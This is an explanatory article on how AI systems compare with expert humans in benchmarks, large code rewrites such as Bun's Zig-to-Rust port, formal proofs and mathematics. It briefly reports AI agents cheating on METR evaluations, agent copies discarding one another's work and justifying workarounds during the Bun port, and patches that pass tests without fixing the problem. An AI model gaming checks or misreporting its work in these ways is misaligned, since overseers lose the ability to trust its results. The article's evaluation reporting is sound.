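# Can AI match expert humans at research, design and engineering?

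## What would it mean for AI to match an expert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems, draft legal documents and plan experiments, all of which people train for years to do. Researchers test whether the systems do this work as well as experts, with widely varying results. In the autumn of 2026, the best systems scored close to 100% on some tests of expert skill and below 20% on others. Much of that spread arises because the tests use different definitions of expert work and different criteria for whether a result is good enough.

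Each system is built around a model, a neural network that takes an input and produces an output. It is trained on very large amounts of text, code and images. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a computer, a code editor or a browser. Each round of acting and reading the result is called a turn. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, counted 24 turns per task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of office assignments.

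A benchmark score reflects both a model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Changing the scaffold can change the score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7% with the test's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

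### Tasks, projects, jobs and fields

People who ask whether AI can match an expert may be asking about a task, a project, a job or the work of a whole field. A task is one assignment with a brief and a deliverable, such as fixing a bug or drawing a chart. A project is many tasks over weeks or months, and somebody has to decide what the tasks are and notice when an early result means the plan was wrong. A job adds clients, colleagues and responsibility for problems nobody has raised. The work of a field is everything its members do collectively, including choosing which questions deserve attention and catching one another's mistakes.

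A case in *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, shows the difference between completing a task and doing a job. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would keep her eligible for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not mention that her eligibility would run out around the end of August 2027, because the rule requires two years of residence in the five years before the sale. The agent completed the task, but a tax adviser who left a client unaware of that deadline would have done the job badly.

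Conversely, a system can solve a problem that had defeated a whole field and still be unable to do a junior job in that field, because most of the job is other kinds of work.

### Which human?

AI can be compared with the median professional, an experienced expert, the best individual alive, or the best team. These standards can differ widely. A chess program that beats the median club player may lose to every grandmaster, and much engineering work is beyond any one person, however skilled.

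Calling an AI "superhuman" means little without specifying which humans it is being compared with. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. That is superhuman relative to the median test-taker, but it doesn't show how the model compares with those who used the fewest actions. OpenAI's Charter, which EconoTimes also quotes, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which humans. A heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, "Professional outputs that match industry standards", is similarly unclear, since industries include both good and mediocre professionals.

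Researchers compare AI with an expert baseline, which is how well skilled people perform on the same task under stated limits on time and tools. Those limits matter as much as the choice of people, because an engineer with a week and her usual software, which may now include AI, is much harder to match than the same engineer with two hours and no software.

The distinction between automation and assistance also affects almost every number. Automation means the system does the work so that a person no longer has to, while assistance means a person stays in charge and uses the system to work faster or better. Assistance can be useful at a much lower level of quality, because the person can throw out bad output.

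### Five ways of comparing

The easiest comparison to make is a score on a fixed metric. A benchmark has a set of tasks and usually a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Anyone can repeat the measurement, and with a good verifier the score doesn't depend on personal judgement. Researchers also use such scores to calculate other measures, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. But much expert work has no verifier, and a system may pass the check without doing the task. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted cheating (METR, 2026).

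In a blind comparison, professionals review unlabeled work from a human and a model and say which they prefer. They can judge clarity, relevance and layout, which no test suite covers. But preferring one piece to the other does not show that it was fit to use, and graders who spend an hour on a document will not find out how it holds up over the following year.

Acceptance by a paying client is closer to how the market judges work. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, measures whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. Acceptance is strong evidence about the project as a whole, but weaker evidence about hidden faults, which the client may have hired an expert specifically to avoid. A rejection gives little idea of how close the work came to being acceptable.

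An employer can instead grade an AI system's work as it would grade its own staff's, using a rubric (a list of criteria for the work). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) did this at the research group Epoch AI. The leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but their work on every task would still have needed revision. The criteria they missed may also be the harder ones. This method comes closest to testing whether anyone would hand the work over to AI, but the study covers only one employer and a modest number of tasks.

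For open-ended tasks, where the worker must also decide what would count as a good result, specialists often have to read the finished proof, design or paper and judge whether it is correct, new and worth having. Such reviews are slow, and reviewers disagree. Reviewers also mostly see successes. A paper that passes review shows that a system can produce one such result, but not how many attempts failed or how much a person guided the work.

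### When a benchmark stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them, which can happen within months. Buntz notes that every leading system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 99.9% on that test (with OpenAI's own scaffold), 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. That same month, Artificial Analysis put the model at 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. By late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) described Terminal-Bench 4.0 as saturated.

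AI can saturate a benchmark without mastering the underlying skill. The questions can then no longer measure further progress, so test-makers write harder ones. GDPx, which Kan and colleagues built at the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, materials science and software engineering. The best score was 12% when the benchmark opened on 1 November 2026 and 19.3% by the end of the month. Some of the shortfall comes from safety filters, which stop certain models from attempting tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

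A test can also be contaminated, meaning that its answers were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Developers can cause a milder version of this problem without any leak by training a model on exercises that closely resemble the test, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. Both raise the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Keeping questions secret or using work too recent to be in any training data helps prevent leaks, but developers still have an incentive to train models for well-known tests.

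### A worked example: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large blind comparison across ordinary professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those they classed as mostly digital. People with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which averaged five human reviews each.

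The conference presentation of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) prints one task in full, about a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New members may stay on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierge has to write the procedure for booking them in. Whoever does the task gets one document with the steps and another with screenshots, and must return a branded PDF that the rest of the team can follow.

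OpenAI reports scores on 220 of the tasks, which take a professional an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours. It recruited other experts from the same occupations as graders. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so a model's score rests on nearly 2,000 comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

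The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the grader ranked the model's work above the human's or level with it. OpenAI's researchers call 50% the parity line, but this is a little low because ties count for the model. If the two were equally good and a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie, each would win 45% and the model's figure would be 55%. The model is compared with one experienced professional, which is a fairly high standard, but not with the best person in the occupation or a team.

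On GDPval in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 12.5% and GPT-5 scored 39.0%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, just short of 50%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published scores of 84.9% for that model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. EconoTimes observed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September gave no GDPval score. It is therefore less certain how well the newest models perform, though they are unlikely to score lower.

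The scale is also close to its upper limit. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and when Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts regrade comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured the model. So some of the 15% of comparisons that GPT-5.5 still loses probably reflect disagreement among graders. Patwardhan and colleagues proposed replacing the human deliverables with those of strong models once necessary. The benchmark could then still rank models, but its score would no longer compare AI with people.

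### Why parity on GDPval does not automate a job

A GDPval prompt contains everything the worker needs to know, whereas in an office, finding out what the assignment is can take up much of the day. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but the headline score does not measure this. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge.

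GDPval also tests only part of each occupation. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o sort each occupation's tasks into digital and non-digital ones, and counted the occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by importance and frequency. Registered nurses are on the list, but a model that writes better care documents than a nurse has matched her at only part of her job, and not the part most patients would think of first. The 44 occupations also cover little of research and engineering. They include software developers, mechanical engineers and industrial engineers, but no scientists. Kan and colleagues object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that many everyday tasks cannot justify the price of the best models. Their 19.3% on GDPx is not directly comparable with GDPval's 84.9%, because GDPx grades some of its fields pass-or-fail rather than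 by which of two documents is better.

Even on the tasks that GDPval does cover, somebody has to find out whether this is one of the model's good days. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what that costs. Let H be the time an expert needs for the task, M the model's time, R the time an expert needs to review its work, and w the model's win rate. If the expert tries the model once and does the task herself whenever the result falls short, the gain in speed is

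H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

GPT-5 took four or five minutes per task, about 90 times faster than the expert's 404, but reviewing its output took 109 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so after counting review and the work the expert had to redo, the 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert was slower than working alone. A win rate of 85%, with the other figures unchanged, would raise the gain to about 2.3. Even a model that never lost could not exceed 3.6 if a person spent 109 minutes checking each piece. The calculation somewhat understates the gain, because reviewers get quicker with practice and human work needs review too. But the large savings come only when people can stop checking, and they can't tell from a win rate when that is safe.

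Whether AI matches an expert depends on how bad its failures are. Experts who rated the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a human's most often found them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The formula leaves out the harm such mistakes cause, but an employer who wants to remove the reviewer has to consider it.

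If GDPval scores closely tracked usefulness at work, use of new models should grow most in the departments where scores rose most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) looked for that pattern among the company's business customers. Across 19 departments, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval and growth in use of the strongest models was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments, the correlation could be due to chance.

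## Can AI do the work of expert software engineers?

In 2026, AI agents finished several software projects that would have taken teams of engineers a year or more. In each, experts chose the goal and supervised the work, while agents wrote most or all of the code. These projects had unusually clear definitions of success. Results are more mixed when the goal is vaguer or when other engineers have to maintain the code.

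### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler, which translates source code into machine code, rejects programs that contain them.

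*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use at list prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no time left to fix bugs or add features, and he writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig.

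Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should carry over to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for other copies of Claude. For each file, one copy translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried this method on three files before running it on all 1,448, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak.

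The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The copies shared a folder, and some used commands that set aside or threw away the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, some copies began writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the instructions when something looked off, and he rarely corrected code by hand.

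Bun's test suite made this possible. It contains more than a million checks, and people had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it worked on the Rust version without changes. When the agents first ran the whole suite on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner made the new code part of the official version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip. He had not skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running.

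Even so, at least 19 regressions got through, meaning features that used to work had broken. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the Zig version both checked a result and carried out a necessary step. The Rust equivalent is left out of the released program, so the step never ran, and part of Bun's development server broke. In another, a leftover placeholder number cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The team has fixed all 19. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one and runs 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks.

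Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his own employer's model. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026), an outside developer, found evidence of this by inspecting the copy on his computer.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, similarly used AI agents to rewrite the scaffold behind its Copilot coding agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović (2026), *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in model use. Stephen Toub, who led it, also spent about three weeks of his own time, according to Engineer's Codex (2026), *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*,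 estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's colleagues connected the new program to other languages and reviewed the changes. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer, one of the most senior technical ranks at Microsoft, and Sumner had written the first version of the program he was porting, so the two projects are weak evidence of what an average engineer could do with the same agents.

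Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, Toub's team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions during the migration. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used 128 pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for a reviewer to read closely, and no human read all of the new code. The team relied partly on existing end-to-end tests, which check a program's behaviour from the user's side. These tests ran against the new code throughout, according to Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026). For one component, Toub split the work among 15 agent sessions, each on a separate copy of the code.

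In GitHub's own measurements, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times faster when it ran inside another program, a mode that was still optional in October. Some of the gain comes from Rust rather than the quality of the agents' work, since Rust programs usually run faster than the same programs in TypeScript.

Other companies have needed more people. Engineer's Codex reports that a core team of six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rewrote its web application in just under six months with help from agents. Both projects were still fast for complete rewrites, which software companies used to avoid because they cost a lot and gave users little.

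### Proofs for 123 libraries

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, while formal verification proves that it has some property for every input in a defined range. An engineer writes down the property, called the specification, and then a proof in a language that a proof checker can read. This used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

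In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length.

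The team started from the libraries' 239 existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The team turned each test's expected outcome into a general statement that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected it. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

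The attempt to prove that programs wouldn't crash also exposed bugs, because no valid proof exists for a program that can crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The few weeks spent on the library proofs can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, because the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. The proofs for the 123 libraries mostly show that certain programs don't crash, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass. They also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread of instructions at a time, and they cover only the parts of each library that the test programs reach. Claude found no proof for some programs. The comparison does support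 the claim that writing proofs, which used to take scarce specialists years, now takes much less effort. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is closer in kind to the seL4 result.

### Two factoring records

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on it being hard to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a published list of such numbers. The record had been 829 bits since 2020, but it was broken twice within 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

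The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips that also run AI models, and did not need a new method of factoring. Lu and Weis used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Adapting the software is specialised engineering, because it has many stages and each has to run well on hardware it was not designed for. The records are therefore much stronger evidence about engineering skill than about mathematical ability.

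### Why such projects suit agents

All four projects had a reliable way to tell success from failure. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the two numbers. Rocq rejects invalid proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considered proof writing one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the checker makes them try again. For a port, the old program shows what the new one should do, and there is usually a test suite as well. With these checks, agents can try things and fail for days without a person reviewing each attempt. The work also divides into many parts, so dozens of agents can do it at once.

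These checks contain much human expertise. Sumner began writing Zig in April 2021, and by the time of the port, Bun's tests recorded five years of decisions about what the program should do. The agents had to reproduce the results of those decisions but did not have to make them. Similarly, the specifications for the 123 libraries came from fuzz tests that people had written. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but the limits of the no-crash proofs support it.

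The checks are also incomplete. Engineer's Codex points out that when agents rewrite an old program, they miss behaviour that nobody has written down or tested. For example, none of the million checks on Bun included a project with enough files to reach its limit on file names, and people found the fault only when they used the program.

New products are harder, because often nobody knows at the start what the result should be. Engineer's Codex gives the examples of how an interface should feel and whether a feature needs to exist, which teams tend to settle by trial and error. Agents can produce the code for a new product. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers directed the company's Codex agent as it built a product from an empty folder. After five months they had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. But the amount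 of code is weak evidence that the product is any good. An outsider can check Bun by running the old and new versions side by side. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, so its makers have to find out from users whether they built the right thing.

### What software benchmarks measure

Most software benchmarks also rely on automatic checks, so they tend to favour the work agents do best. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command-line task, such as building a program from source or repairing a server, and then runs tests on the result. The best systems had saturated version 4.0 by late November.

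Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026) is closer to the large rewrites, but harder in one respect, because the agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times and look at some example tests, but has to work out the rest from the program's behaviour. In an early result from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch guessed that this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, a wide range because no human has done the task under the same conditions. The agent only has to match the original program, so MirrorCode measures the ability to carry out a long project better than the ability to decide what to build.

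The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had done original security research while breaking into a simulated company network.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Engineers expect one another's code to do more than pass the tests. Somebody will have to read and change it for years, so it should also be clear, follow the project's conventions and leave the rest of the program unchanged. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which contributions are good enough to merge.

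In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR tested how far these judgements differ from automatic scores. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its patch (its change to the code) passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI, along with 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only about 68% of the human patches, so a rejection depends partly on who reviews the patch and how strict they are. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

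Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but did not properly solve the problem. Others broke something elsewhere in the program, and others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. Better tests could catch the first two kinds of failure. Checking for the third is harder to automate, because maintainers don't write down everything they expect and don't always agree with one another.

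The study tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Later models did better, although approval by maintainers seems to have risen more slowly than test scores. The figure of one half describes systems about a year older than those that ported Bun and the Copilot runtime, so today's rate is probably lower. The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge was large enough that a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, grades whether a maintainer could merge the code, not just whether it runs.

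METR's agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person whose patch is rejected usually gets comments and sends a better version. Sumner gave every file two reviewers and a round of corrections before counting it as done, and when the same fault kept coming back, he changed the instructions for all the agents. This kind of supervision may explain part of the difference between a rejected patch and a finished port. In both of the big rewrites, it came from an engineer who knew what good code for that program looked like.

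## Can AI do frontier mathematics?

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. Between May and November 2026, they helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. A computer can check every step of a proof, so there is less doubt about these results than about most software. The AI's share of the work is harder to determine, because people posed the problems and in some cases also found the approach.

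### From school contests to open problems

In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold. Olympiad problems are hard, but contestants have only a few hours for them and the setters already know the answers. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time a language model had solved a fairly famous open problem. OpenAI published ten more results in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and 706 results at once in October.

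The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results that he had found with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, so the basic strategy was human. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, but few people noticed because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

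### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1, get rarer at an irregular rate as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that puts a tight limit on the error in this estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

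The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros matter because each one adds a wave to the count of primes. A larger real part makes the wave grow faster, so the true count can differ more from the estimate.

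Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. By his own account, he supplied the strategy and Claude did much of the mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints parts of that account.

The strategy came from a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One of its proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero many times over at the points to be counted. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he identified where to look for the same effect in the real one. Claude then suggested how to imitate the repeated zeros with a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or a thousand if X is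 a million. Alpöge writes that from about this point "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The work took about six weeks. It started from a result that OpenAI's model had produced and OpenAI had published on 6 October, so one company's AI built partly on the work of another's.

Claude had failed at the same problem during the summer. When Anthropic asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis, it did not find a proof but found a better bound on where the zeros can lie. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The failure in the summer suggests that Alpöge's guidance made a difference, although the model may also have improved since then. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but his account does not present Claude as able to work alone.

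No mathematician has a finished proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page manuscript that attempts one, but he says it is far from ready.

### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and a short note instead of a conventional paper. Experts found the note baffling, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI in mathematics, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

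Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura, who started the project in 2013, introduces it in *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty* (2025) with a small example about odd numbers. The following proof, also about odd numbers, shows that two of them always add up to an even number:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat)
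    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a + 1) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the second line assumes that m and n are each one more than twice some number, which means they are odd. The third line is the claim that m + n is twice some number c.

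The proof begins on the fourth line. That line and the next use the assumptions to obtain numbers a and b such that m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The last line sets c to a + b + 1 and uses a routine named omega to prove that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) equals 2(a + b + 1).

Lean turns these lines into a longer proof that spells out every inference. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each inference against the rules of Lean's logic. If the author had proposed a + b instead, the two sides of the equation would differ by 2, omega would fail, and Lean would report an error on that line. Nobody has to trust omega, because the kernel would reject a bad inference whether it came from omega, a person or an AI.

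Longer proofs work the same way, but they build on theorems that Lean has already checked. Most of these theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly two million lines. Alpöge's proof is more than eight times as long as Mathlib.

An author can still mislead readers without breaking any rule of logic, for instance by changing a definition so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" proves something trivial. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched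 it exactly.

Lean itself could have a fault, so they also ran several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results at MIT. One checker, nanoda, went through the whole proof in 28 minutes. Older versions of two others gave no verdict because they could not handle one type of definition in the code, but a newer version of one accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein confirmed that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions that describe how primes fall into sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

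Developers can also use this kind of verdict in training. They can have a model attempt many proofs, let Lean reject the faulty ones, and use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce proofs like those that passed. Lean also shows where a proof failed, so an agent can repair that part.

### Yang–Mills, and whether the theorem is the right one

*Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of physical theory in 1954. Physicists now use such theories to describe the forces between particles. The simplest quantum version, "pure" Yang–Mills theory, describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without the matter they act on. Calculations with such theories agree very well with experiments, but they produce infinities that physicists have to remove. Nobody had shown that a consistent mathematical object lay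 behind the calculations.

The Millennium problem has two parts. The first is to construct the theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The second is to prove that its particles have a "mass gap", meaning that none can be lighter than some fixed positive mass. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean proof of the first part. The second part was still open in late November.

OpenAI chose the problem and took the result, unasked, to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee did not need to. It was checking whether the definitions in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in early November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

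Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem had been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. The Riemann hypothesis had not posed this difficulty, because its statement takes up a few lines and was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. A physical theory needs many definitions, and, as with a software specification, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether they are the right ones.

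The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on, so at least part of the approach came from people. OpenAI names only itself as the author, so an outsider can't easily tell what its staff contributed and what the model did.

### Two assumptions about fast algorithms

Theoretical computer scientists study how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the input. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the number of steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map. The standard method takes about n³ steps.

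For decades, nobody managed to reduce either exponent by any fixed amount. Researchers came to assume that this was impossible for both problems, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

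These improvements have no practical use. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring the overhead of a more complicated method. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the assumptions ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, so even a tiny one refutes them, and the arguments that relied on them no longer hold.

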